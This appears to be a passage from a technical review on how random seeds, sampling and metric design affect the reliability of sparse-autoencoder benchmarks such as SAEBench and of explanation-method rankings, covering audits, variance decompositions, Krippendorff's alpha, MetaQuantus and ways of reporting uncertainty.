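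Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined eight evaluations of sparse autoencoders into *SAEBench*, which has become the standard benchmark, and ran it on over 200 autoencoders. They required all metrics to be "deterministic and reproducible". Fixing the random seed can satisfy this requirement, but a different seed would still change the score.

### Where chance enters SAEBench

SAEBench has more sources of randomness than infidelity or max-sensitivity, where the noise comes from random input perturbations. A new seed can change which latents the evaluator scores, which texts go into the training and test sets, and the result of training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as a person's profession, from activations or latents. The square-root law for averages therefore describes only part of the noise.

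| Evaluation | What it measures | Where chance enters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a probe that sees only the k most relevant latents | Sampling of 4,000 training and 1,000 test texts per task |
| sae-probes | The same, on 113 tasks instead of 35 | Probe training with cross-validation |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | How much of a probe's bias disappears when N latents are set to zero | Sampling of texts, probe training |
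| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether zeroing N latents harms the probe for one concept more than the others | Sampling of texts, probe training |
| Automated interpretation | How well a language model predicts a latent's activity from a description | Choice of 1,000 latents, sampling of texts, the language model's answers |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity and leave others alone | Training of the mask that selects the latents |

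In one SCR task, a probe learns to tell professors from nurses using only texts about male professors and female nurses, so it partly learns gender. The evaluator sets the N latents most related to gender to zero and tests the probe on balanced texts. The score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where the three accuracies belong to the probe after zeroing, the probe before zeroing, and a probe trained on profession directly. TPP is also a difference of accuracies. It subtracts the average accuracy loss of the other concepts' probes from that of the target concept's probe.

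For automated interpretation, GPT-4o mini writes a description of each latent from texts that activate it. It then predicts which of 14 test texts activate the latent. Ten of these are random, two are the strongest examples, and two are sampled with a bias towards strong activations.

The sae-probes evaluation was added to the benchmark later. The *SAE Probes Benchmark* packages classification tasks from an earlier study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues so that they run on any compatible sparse autoencoder.

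### Five reseeds of the same autoencoder

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) is an audit of SAEBench by one of its co-authors. It measured how much the benchmark's scores change with the seed. The main test ran each of the six evaluations five times on one autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B model. Chanin turned off activation storage between runs to keep them independent. The other three autoencoders were a smaller one for the same model, one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama-3.1-8B. RAVEL ran only on the two Gemma autoencoders, because SAEBench has no RAVEL data for the other two models.

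| Evaluation | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Same, other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.2–0.3% |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.4–0.9% |
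| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 1.6–2.9% |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 3.0–4.6% |
| SCR, top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 2.8–27% |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 5.7–18% |

The two RAVEL rows are less contradictory than they look, because SAEBench defines disentanglement as the average of two scores that mostly move in opposite directions when the seed changes. The scores are cause (the edit changes the intended fact) and isolation (it leaves other facts alone). Each has a standard deviation of almost 0.02, so their average would have one of about 0.013 if they varied independently. The actual figure is 0.001, so a seed that raises one score lowers the other by nearly the same amount.

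TPP's coefficient of variation is 23% partly because its mean is small. Its standard deviation is slightly smaller than that of SCR top-500, but its mean is less than a third as large. The small mean has a more extreme effect when only two latents are removed. The standard deviation falls to 0.001, as low as any in the table, but the coefficient of variation is 19% because the mean is 0.005.

The coefficient of variation understates noise for scores that start well above zero. Chanin also scored an autoencoder with random weights, using three reseeds and a reduced set-up for some evaluations. On automated interpretation it got 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the trained one. The trained autoencoder's standard deviation of 0.010 is only 1.3% of its mean but about 10% of the gap between the two scores. For TPP top-10, the corresponding percentages are 63% and 66%, so the noise is large by either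 measure.

### Fixed and random latents

By default, each run of automated interpretation samples a new set of 1,000 latents. Chanin also ran a version with the same 1,000 latents every time, to separate the noise caused by sampling latents from other noise.

| Autoencoder | Random latents, mean (SD) | Fixed latents, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 65,000 latents | 0.839 (0.004) | 0.846 (0.002) |
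| Gemma, 16,000 latents | 0.820 (0.003) | 0.829 (0.003) |
| GPT-2 small | 0.868 (0.003) | 0.867 (0.002) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.860 (0.004) | 0.858 (0.003) |

Fixing the latents roughly halves the variance averaged over the four autoencoders, but five reseeds of each are too few to rule out chance. Chanin attributes the remaining noise to the language model that acts as judge. The test texts could also explain it, if a new seed redraws them too. With 14 independent predictions at 84% accuracy, the score for one latent has a standard deviation of 0.098, so the mean over 1,000 latents has a standard deviation of 0.003, about as much as Chanin observed.

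Scoring the same latents in every run makes the score more repeatable but not more accurate for the whole autoencoder, because a set that happens to be easy to describe stays easy in every rerun. On the larger Gemma autoencoder, the fixed set scored 0.007 higher than the average for the random sets. An evaluator also cannot use the same latents for two autoencoders, since latent 17 in one has no particular relation to latent 17 in the other.

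The mean score can also be stable when the scores of individual latents are not. Van der Ben and colleagues tested a detection score similar to the one in SAEBench. They explained and scored about 250 latents five times, each time using ten example texts drawn from the 100 that activated the latent most strongly. Lasting differences between latents accounted for 18% of the variance in scores for the small model Pythia-160M and 7% for Apertus-8B. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. Identifying the most interpretable latents therefore takes far more repetition than estimating the average score.

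They also conclude that the choices of corpus, examples, explaining model and wording together cause more variance than the autoencoder's architecture. For detection on Apertus-8B, the corpus accounted for 50% of the variance and the architecture for 11%. But mean scores stayed fairly stable, so much of this variance must come from the scores of individual latents moving in different directions, which largely cancels out when averaged over hundreds of latents. The result is therefore weaker evidence against comparing average scores than against ranking latents.

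### The minimum reliable difference

Suppose a researcher scores two autoencoders once each. If the two runs are independent and each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds, the gap between the scores has a variance of $2\sigma^2$. With a known $\sigma$, the scores of two equally good autoencoders would differ by more than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 2.77\sigma$ in only 5% of comparisons.

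In practice, the researcher has only an estimate $s$. Five reseeds leave four degrees of freedom, so the multiplier has to come from Student's t distribution, which allows for the error in $s$. The minimum reliable difference is then

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414\, s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For sae-probes with k = 5, this is 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 is not evidence that one autoencoder is better. For SCR top-500, it is 0.086, about a quarter of the score.

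Averaging over S reseeds of each autoencoder reduces the threshold. Chanin gives the formula

$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}},$$

and states that it comes to roughly 1.6 standard deviations with three seeds and 1.0 with five. The formula actually gives 2.27 and 1.46. The figures in the text match a version without the factor $\sqrt{2}$, which would be the margin of error for one autoencoder's average instead of the difference between two. A researcher who used them would declare a difference between equally good autoencoders in about 12% of comparisons with three seeds and 15% with five, instead of the intended 5%. The table uses the formula.

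| Evaluation | One seed each (3.93s) | Three seeds each (2.27s) | Five seeds each (1.46s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| SCR, top-500 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.031 |

The last column applies when $s$ is calculated from the ten new scores. A researcher who takes $s$ from Chanin's five reseeds still has only four degrees of freedom and needs a multiplier of 1.76.

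Applying one autoencoder's threshold to another is also risky. Chanin writes that the standard deviations differ by up to about a factor of two across the four autoencoders, but the audit's full tables contain much larger differences. For SCR top-500, the standard deviation is 0.007 on the Llama autoencoder and 0.060 on the GPT-2 one. The GPT-2 value implies a single-seed threshold of 0.24, which is higher than that autoencoder's mean score of 0.22.

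Evaluation noise is very unlikely to explain the 30 to 40% advantage over other designs that Karvonen and colleagues report for Matryoshka autoencoders (described below) on SCR. Their main results use 20 latents, where the audit's coefficients of variation are about 2 to 3% and the single-seed threshold is about 9 to 13% of the score. On TPP, even the difference between a trained autoencoder and a random one falls just short of the threshold. In the test with random weights, the trained autoencoder scored 0.046 on TPP top-10 and the random one scored 0.002, a difference of 0.044. With three reseeds each and the standard deviations from that test, the minimum reliable difference is about 0.047.

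### Evaluation noise and training-seed noise

A minimum reliable difference applies to two particular trained autoencoders. Researchers usually want to know whether one design is better than another, but training the same design again with a new seed produces a different autoencoder, sometimes a very different one. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can look converged while decoder directions from different seeds are hardly more alike than random ones.

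Training runs and evaluations combine in the same way as inputs and draws. With R training runs per design and S evaluations of each run, the gap between two designs has a variance of

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{RS}\right).$$

If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 0.02 and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ is 0.01, the gap has a standard error of 0.032 with a single training run and a single evaluation. Evaluating the same run five times reduces it only to 0.029, but five training runs with one evaluation each reduce it to 0.014.

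Chanin examined training noise with four variants of the Matryoshka design. In this design, the first latents must be able to reconstruct the activations without the rest, as must several larger groups that contain them. The variants differed only in how many group sizes each training step used, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and scored nine checkpoints from each run, which gives 108 values per metric. The analysis splits their variance into three parts:

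- the variance between the averages of the four variants, which is the signal
- the variance between training seeds of the same variant
- the variance between checkpoints of the same run

Each part is then expressed as a share of the total.

| Metric | Training seed | Checkpoint | Variant (signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
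| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

The checkpoint share combines evaluation noise with real changes during training, so it doesn't measure either one separately. When a metric improves steadily, the share makes the signal look smaller than it is.

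Chanin simulated 5,000 data sets of pure noise to determine which variant shares were too large to be chance. The share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand of these data sets. Only 7 of the 34 metrics had a share above 0.20: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL disentanglement.

The simulation treats all 108 values as independent, but the nine checkpoints of a run share its training seed. Allowing for this leaves only weak evidence that the variants differ on RAVEL disentanglement. If they were equally good, the variance of their three-seed averages would still be about a third of the training-seed variance, or 0.09 of the total. The observed share is 0.25, or 2.9 times as much, and chance alone would produce a ratio that high about one time in ten. For sae-probes with k = 1, the ratio is about 10, which chance would produce less than one time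 in a hundred, so the evidence of a difference there is still sound.

For nine metrics, including SCR top-10, TPP top-10 and sparse probing with k = 1, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds. A researcher who trained each variant only once would therefore have reported a winner that depended on the seed. This pattern would be expected if the metrics can't detect any difference between these variants. As Chanin notes, though, it doesn't prove that a metric is bad, because three random picks from four variants are all different 38% of the time.

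The variants may also be nearly equal in quality. Chanin trained a second group of four autoencoders that differed much more in both design and number of active latents. The metrics gave broadly similar rankings for this group, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 between pairs of metrics, compared with 0.08 for the similar variants. SAEBench can therefore be useful for comparing very different designs, even if it can't resolve the small differences that researchers often test.

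### Repeatable scores can measure the wrong thing

Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained autoencoder, so that each latent was active on the same texts but contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the scores for sae-probes and automated interpretation were unchanged to three decimal places. These evaluations use only the encoder, so they can't detect a shuffled decoder, even when averaged over many seeds. The RAVEL disentanglement score, which depends on both the encoder and the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

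A different problem with TPP and SCR is that scores can fall as training proceeds. TPP with 50 or more latents declined for all four autoencoders in the second group, and SCR top-10 declined for two of them. Chanin takes this as a sign that the metrics are faulty. The decline could also be a real effect if longer training splits a concept across more latents, so that removing a fixed number of latents removes less of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that splitting explains why SCR gets worse in larger autoencoders.

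Synthetic data can help decide between these explanations, because the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, then compared their scores with their true quality, measured by how closely their decoders matched those directions. Sparse probing with 16 latents had rank correlations with true quality of 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the type of task. The correlation for TPP top-10 was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, so better autoencoders tended to score worse at the larger setting. Even with 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher on SCR than one built directly from the true features.

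These results are good reason to distrust TPP top-10 and SCR with many latents. The case against SCR with few latents is weaker. Chanin calls 10 latents the standard setting, but Karvonen and colleagues focus on 20, where the correlation with true quality was still positive. Chanin also argues that sampling noise can't explain why the correlation for SCR top-10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variations of the synthetic data, but each correlation is based on only five autoencoders, which gives a standard error of around 0.5.

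On the simplest synthetic tasks, sparse probing gave nearly all the trained autoencoders scores above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Scores this close to the maximum are very repeatable but can't separate good autoencoders from better ones. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real text and a real language model, so Chanin couldn't test them in this way. The training experiments all used Gemma-2-2B and only three training seeds, so their estimates of each source's share of the variance are rough.

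Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Chanin's co-authors on SAEBench do not appear to have published a reply. The documentation for version 0.6.0 of the software, *SAE Bench*, predates the audit and lists both metrics alongside sae-probes. It recommends training autoencoders at several levels of sparsity to guard against statistical noise, but does not recommend repeating an evaluation with new seeds. It also warns that changing the batch size can slightly alter some results.

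## Can noise change which explanation method ranks first?

Noise can put the worse of two methods first. How often this happens depends on the true gap between them compared with the error in measuring that gap. Suppose method A's true score is better than method B's by $\delta$, and the measured gap varies around $\delta$ with a standard error of $\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}$. If the variation is roughly Gaussian, as it usually is for averages over many draws, B comes out ahead with probability

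$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$.

In the earlier example with 100 inputs and 10 draws per input, a score had a standard error of 0.0095 on a rerun with the same inputs. If A and B get separate draws, the gap between them has a standard error of $0.0095\sqrt{2} = 0.0134$. With a true gap of 0.01, the ratio is 0.75 and B wins 23% of the time. Two teams that each ran this evaluation once would name different winners in 35% of cases. With 100 draws per input, the ratio rises to 2.4 and the chance of a wrong order falls below 1%. (Scoring both methods on the same draws can also shrink the error of the gap.)

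Noise makes a comparison inconclusive more often than it puts the wrong method first. If the standard error of the gap between two methods' scores is known, the minimum reliable difference is 1.96 standard errors. When the true gap is exactly that large, noise reverses the order in only 2.5% of runs, but the measured gap is smaller than this minimum in half of all runs.

The risk that noise changes which method ranks first grows quickly when many methods have similar scores. The table gives the chance that the best method doesn't rank first, assuming it leads every rival by the same amount and every score has an independent Gaussian error of the same size.

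| True lead ÷ standard error of the gap | 2 methods | 5 methods | 10 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 60% | 75% |
| 1 | 16% | 37% | 52% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7% | 12% |

Benchmarks often have more than ten methods. Gevaert and colleagues compared 14, and *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 on models that read documents. The winner's score is also biased upward because it was chosen for being the highest. Among ten equally good methods, the top score is on average 1.54 standard errors above its true value. In the example with 10 draws per input, that is 0.015, more than the true gap between A and B. Chanin found that the winner among very similar sparse autoencoders depended on the seed, as one would expect when candidates are this close together.

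### Do different images give the same ranking?

Tomsett and colleagues began this research by asking whether a metric ranks explanation methods in the same order on every image. They used a convolutional network that classifies the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with 86% accuracy. On each image, they scored four explanation methods: the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance backwards through the network) and a fast version of SHAP. They also scored an edge detector, which traces outlines in the image without using the model.

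To measure agreement, they borrowed Krippendorff's alpha from psychological testing, where it shows how far several raters agree. Each image takes the place of a rater who ranks the five methods. The formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Negative values mean systematic disagreement.

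If disagreement is measured by the squared difference in rank and there are no ties, alpha over many images is almost equal to the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two images. The case of two methods is especially simple, because any two images either agree (a correlation of 1) or disagree (−1). If method A wins on a share $p$ of the images, then

$$\alpha \approx p^2 + (1-p)^2 - 2p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2.$$

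When two methods are compared and one wins on 60% of images, alpha is only 0.04. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. To reach 0.65, the same method would have to win on 90% of images.

Tomsett and colleagues calculated alpha for two versions of the deletion score, one removing the most relevant pixels first and the other the least relevant. They also calculated it for a faithfulness score that correlates each pixel's attribution with the drop in output when that pixel is replaced. The deletion scores in the table use 100 removal steps.

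| Score | Five methods, dataset mean | Five methods, random colours | No edge detector, dataset mean | No edge detector, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Every value is well below 0.65, and the 99.9% confidence intervals extend only about 0.02 in either direction, so sampling error can't explain the low values. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that a method's average score does not reliably predict how faithful it will be on future images.

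This is right for a single image. It doesn't follow that the ranking of the averages is unreliable. The 95% confidence intervals for the average deletion scores were so narrow that they are barely visible in the published plots, because each average covers 10,000 images. The Spearman–Brown formula, another tool from psychological testing, estimates the reliability of ranks averaged over N images as

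$$\frac{N\alpha}{1 + (N-1)\alpha}.$$

Even with an alpha of 0.04, this is 0.998 for 10,000 images, and with an alpha of 0.13 it is still 0.94 for only 100 images. A researcher could therefore rely on a metric with a very low alpha to find out which method is more faithful on average, but a doctor could not rely on it to choose an explanation for one scan.

### Disagreement that more draws won't remove

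Alpha may be low because method A is better on some images and method B on others, or because A is better on all of them but noise in the scores hides this on some. More draws reduce the noise but not real differences between images.

The example with A and B can include both causes. Let A's true lead average 0.01 but vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that B is better on many of them. As before, each draw has a standard deviation of 0.3 for each method, and there are 100 images.

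| Draws per image | Wrong order, same images | Wrong order, new images | Share of images where B scores higher | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 24% | 47% | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 6% | 44% | 0.015 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2.3% | 42% | 0.025 |

With unlimited draws, scores no longer vary between runs, so a rerun on the same images always ranks A first. But B wins on 42% of the images, and alpha stays close to zero. A researcher who saw only the alpha of 0.025 might wrongly conclude that the evaluation needed more draws. Alpha is also a poor guide to whether a rerun would change the winner, since it differs by only 0.022 between the top and bottom rows.

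The same ambiguity affects Tomsett and colleagues' most striking result, the fall in alpha from 0.48 to 0.22 when random colours replaced the dataset mean. They suggest that the colours' randomness may be responsible, and noise does tend to lower alpha. But random colours also change what the deletion score measures, because they destroy different information from a constant replacement. With the same change, alpha rose from 0.24 to 0.28 for the least-relevant-first score and from 0.04 to 0.09 for faithfulness without the edge detector. Added noise wouldn't be expected to raise agreement, so the new replacement must have had some other effect, which could also account for part of the fall in the deletion score's alpha.

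A few repetitions with new random colours would have helped to separate noise from real differences between images. If averaging the scores over repetitions raised alpha towards 0.48, noise would be the main cause of the low value, whereas an alpha that stayed near 0.22 would mean that different methods really do rank best on different images. This would be the test-retest check that Tomsett and colleagues set aside.

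The choice of replacement pixels also changed which method ranked first on average. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, the gradient multiplied by the input scored best with the dataset mean, and SHAP scored best with random colours. The confidence intervals were narrow, so noise is unlikely to explain the change. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector was one of the two best methods with either replacement, even though it ignores the model, so a highly reproducible ranking can still favour a method that doesn't explain the model.

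Agreement between images also varies greatly by metric. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) evaluates attributions that explain why a model is uncertain and reports ranking consistency between 0.14 and 0.86 on a dataset of wines. The metric with a consistency of 0.86 had an average coefficient of variation of 2.6. Scores can vary widely without changing the ranking if they rise and fall together for all methods.

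### Training the model to raise alpha

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to raise alpha by changing how the model is trained. Metrics that mask or blur images give the model inputs unlike its training data, and its erratic responses to them might explain why rankings differ between images. They therefore trained networks on masked and blurred images, on adversarial images (altered slightly to mislead the model), or on both. They also tried focal loss, a training objective that discourages overconfidence. They tested all combinations on five image datasets, using 12 explanation methods, 8 metrics and 100 to 200 images per dataset.

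Combining masked images with focal loss raised alpha by 0.067 on average, and all three changes together raised it by 0.083. Adversarial images alone lowered it by 0.013. Individual results varied widely. On photographs of cars, masked images with focal loss raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for one metric but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for another.

Gomez and Mouchère also estimated what share of the full test set a benchmark needs for the method that wins on most images to stay first with 95% probability. For methods that use the network's last feature maps, the same training reduced this share from 47% to 29%. For methods that perturb the input, it increased the share from 70% to 76%, even though alpha rose by 0.11. Alpha depends on the whole ranking, so it can rise because the lower places become more consistent across images while first place still varies.

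These results concern disagreement between images. None of the eight metrics uses random draws, so rerunning a metric on stored attributions would give the same scores. But some of the explanation methods are random, including one that averages over 8,000 random masks, so part of the disagreement may be noise in the attributions. Gomez and Mouchère did not measure this noise separately.

Retraining is of limited use for explaining an existing model, because it produces a different one. It can also reduce accuracy. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 73.9% after retraining with masked images and focal loss, and to 70.0% with all three changes.

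### Mosaics of four images

A metric can have a high alpha without any change to the model. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes. If the model can tell the classes apart, an explanation of the target class should mark features in the two matching photographs. Precision is the share of positive attribution that falls on those two photographs. For explanation methods that also produce negative attributions, Fresz and colleagues calculated further scores, such as sensitivity and specificity.

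For the ResNet50 network, the alpha of precision was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars, and 0.71 on 10,000 mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For the smaller VGG11 network, every value was below 0.6. The explanation methods and the metric were largely the same for both networks, so alpha isn't a fixed property of a metric.

Alpha also depends on which methods are compared. Removing the edge detector lowered Tomsett and colleagues' highest alpha from 0.48 to 0.37, because the detector's place in the ranking was more consistent than the others'. A benchmark that includes one obviously bad method can therefore look more reliable without separating the good ones any better. For the same reason, the difference between 0.88 and 0.48 is weak evidence that precision is a more reliable metric than the deletion score.

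Once the mosaics and attributions exist, calculating precision involves no random draws. But Fresz and colleagues chose the photographs and their positions at random, and they acknowledge that an unlucky selection could make the task too easy or too hard. They expect such effects to balance out over the number of mosaics they used. Building a second set with a new seed would test this by showing the effect of choosing new inputs.

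### MetaQuantus

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, came closer to measuring run-to-run variation. Their framework, MetaQuantus, tests metrics in two ways:

- Noise resilience: a change too small to alter the prediction should leave the scores and the ranking of methods almost unchanged. The change can be noise of at most 0.001 per pixel, or a random rescaling of the model's weights by about 0.1%.
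- Reactivity: a change large enough to alter the prediction should make the scores clearly different and usually worse.

They made five such changes at a time and repeated the procedure three times. The table shows how often a method kept exactly the same rank on an image after a small change, averaged over changes to the input and to the model. Pixel-flipping is a version of the deletion score, and complexity measures how evenly an attribution is spread over the features.

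| Metric | ImageNet, 3 methods | MNIST, 6 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Random ranking | 0.33 | 0.17 |

On a single image, faithfulness correlation ranked the methods hardly more consistently than chance. Hedström and colleagues suggest that this may be because faithfulness metrics are known to be sensitive to their settings. But the settings stayed the same before and after the small change, so random draws seem a more direct explanation. The metric draws random subsets of pixels, and in this experiment it also replaced them with random values. If each evaluation made new draws, the test in effect reran the metric with a new seed.

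Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of pixel subsets matters more than the replacement values. They tried 12 settings of faithfulness correlation, all with randomly drawn subsets, and found that consistency scores varied little whether pixels were replaced with black, the mean or random values. Pixel-flipping also used random replacement values in the main experiment, but it uses the attribution to select which pixels to remove, and it kept ranks far more often than faithfulness correlation on ImageNet.

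Max-sensitivity gave a dependable ranking even though it used only 10 draws, which makes its scores noisy and much too low. This is probably because the explanation methods differ greatly in stability, so the gaps between their scores are large compared with the noise.

The rates in the table apply to single images, and averaging over images would make the ranking more stable. Hedström and colleagues used 206 images from ImageNet and 1,024 from MNIST, but they don't report how often the method with the best average changed.

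Their other measure of noise resilience is harder to interpret. They compare the scores before and after a small change using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which detects a consistent shift, and treat a high average p-value as a sign of resilience. But if the scores differ only by random noise, with no overall shift, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, however large the noise is. For a metric with no noise, even a tiny shift in the same direction on most images gives a p-value near zero.

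On MNIST, complexity, which involves no random draws, kept every rank but had average p-values of only 0.01 and 0.17 in the two tests. Faithfulness correlation, whose rankings were nearly random, had 0.48 and 0.50. The overall MetaQuantus score averages the p-value measure with the rank measure and two measures of reactivity. It was slightly higher for faithfulness correlation (0.54) than for complexity (0.52). The overall score is therefore a poor guide to run-to-run variation, and the rank measure is more informative.

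van der Ben and colleagues tested reruns directly on language-model explanations of latents. When they redrew the example texts, one metric, called simulation, ranked the latents less consistently than chance would. The true consistency is probably close to zero, since estimates can fall slightly below it by accident. The same metric gave consistent rankings when they only reworded the explanations and kept the evaluation inputs fixed.

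### Comparing an explanation with its inverse

A raw score doesn't show whether an explanation is good for the input in question, because some inputs give high scores to almost any explanation. Evaluators often deal with this by subtracting the score of a random explanation, which introduces another source of noise. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose subtracting the score of the inverse explanation instead. They call the result the Quality Gap Estimate:

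$$\text{QGE} = q(\phi) - q(\phi_{\text{inv}}),$$

where $q$ is any quality score. The inverse $\phi_{\text{inv}}$ contains the same attributions in reverse order, so the most important feature gets the smallest value and the least important gets the largest. For example, the inverse of (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) is (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1). A Quality Gap Estimate near zero means that the explanation's ordering is about average for that input.

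The Quality Gap Estimate was tested on two small tabular datasets, one with ten features and one with nine, where all 3,628,800 and 362,880 possible feature orderings could be evaluated. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between its ranking and that of the original pixel-flipping score was 0.70 on one dataset and 0.74 on the other. A tau of 0.70 means that 85% of pairs stay in the same order. Subtracting the score of one random explanation, instead of the inverse explanation, gave a tau of about 0.50 on both datasets. Averaging the scores of more than six random explanations was needed to match the result from the inverse.

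This advantage depends on drawing new random explanations for each explanation under test. If an evaluator scores one random explanation per input and subtracts the result from every method's score on that input, the ranking stays the same because every score changes by the same amount. The original score is therefore enough to rank methods on a single input, and the inverse is most useful for judging how good an explanation is relative to the alternatives for its input.

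The inverse gave almost no advantage for faithfulness correlation. On ImageNet, it improved the rank correlation by less than 0.01 compared with one random explanation, whereas the improvement for pixel-flipping was between 0.10 and 0.14. Eiras-Franco and colleagues attribute the small gain to the metric's instability between runs. If scores are mostly noise, subtracting the inverse's score is little better than subtracting a random number.

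They also applied MetaQuantus to the Quality Gap Estimate. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the overall score for pixel-flipping rose from 0.579 with a random explanation to 0.801 with the inverse. For two metrics that check whether attributions fall on the right part of the image, it changed by no more than 0.002. Most of the pixel-flipping gain came from reactivity, meaning that the score better distinguished explanations of the intact model and input from explanations of heavily disrupted ones. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a rerun with new random draws would be more likely to rank the same method first.

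## How do benchmark designers report uncertainty?

A reader needs to know the error of the reported scores to judge whether noise could have changed a ranking. Many papers print a number after a ± sign, but depending on the paper, it may be a standard deviation or a standard error, and it may describe the spread over images, random seeds, metrics or evaluation settings.

In a made-up example, an evaluator computes the faithfulness correlation of one explanation method on eight images, then scores the same attributions twice more, each time with a new seed.

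| Image | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| E | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| F | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| G | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| H | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The evaluator could report this result in at least five ways. The first four use only the first seed.

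| Practice | Printed result | Variation it covers | Variation it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interval | 0.70 | None | All |
| Standard deviation over images | 0.70 ± 0.27 | Differences between single images, including noise from the draws | How precise the mean is |
| Standard error over images | 0.70 ± 0.09 | A new sample of images with new draws | Retraining, and errors common to all images |
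| 95% bootstrap interval over images | 0.70 (0.51 to 0.85) | The same as the standard error | The same as the standard error |
| Standard deviation over seeds | 0.70 ± 0.01 | New draws on the same images | The choice of images, and retraining |

The number after the ± sign ranges from 0.01 to 0.27 for the same data. Adding thousands of similar images would leave the standard deviation over images near 0.27 but shrink the standard error towards zero.

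To get the bootstrap interval, the evaluator draws eight images at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and records their mean score. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these means. It extends further below the original mean than above it because image H scored so low. It is also too narrow because there are so few images. The usual formula based on Student's t distribution gives 0.48 to 0.92.

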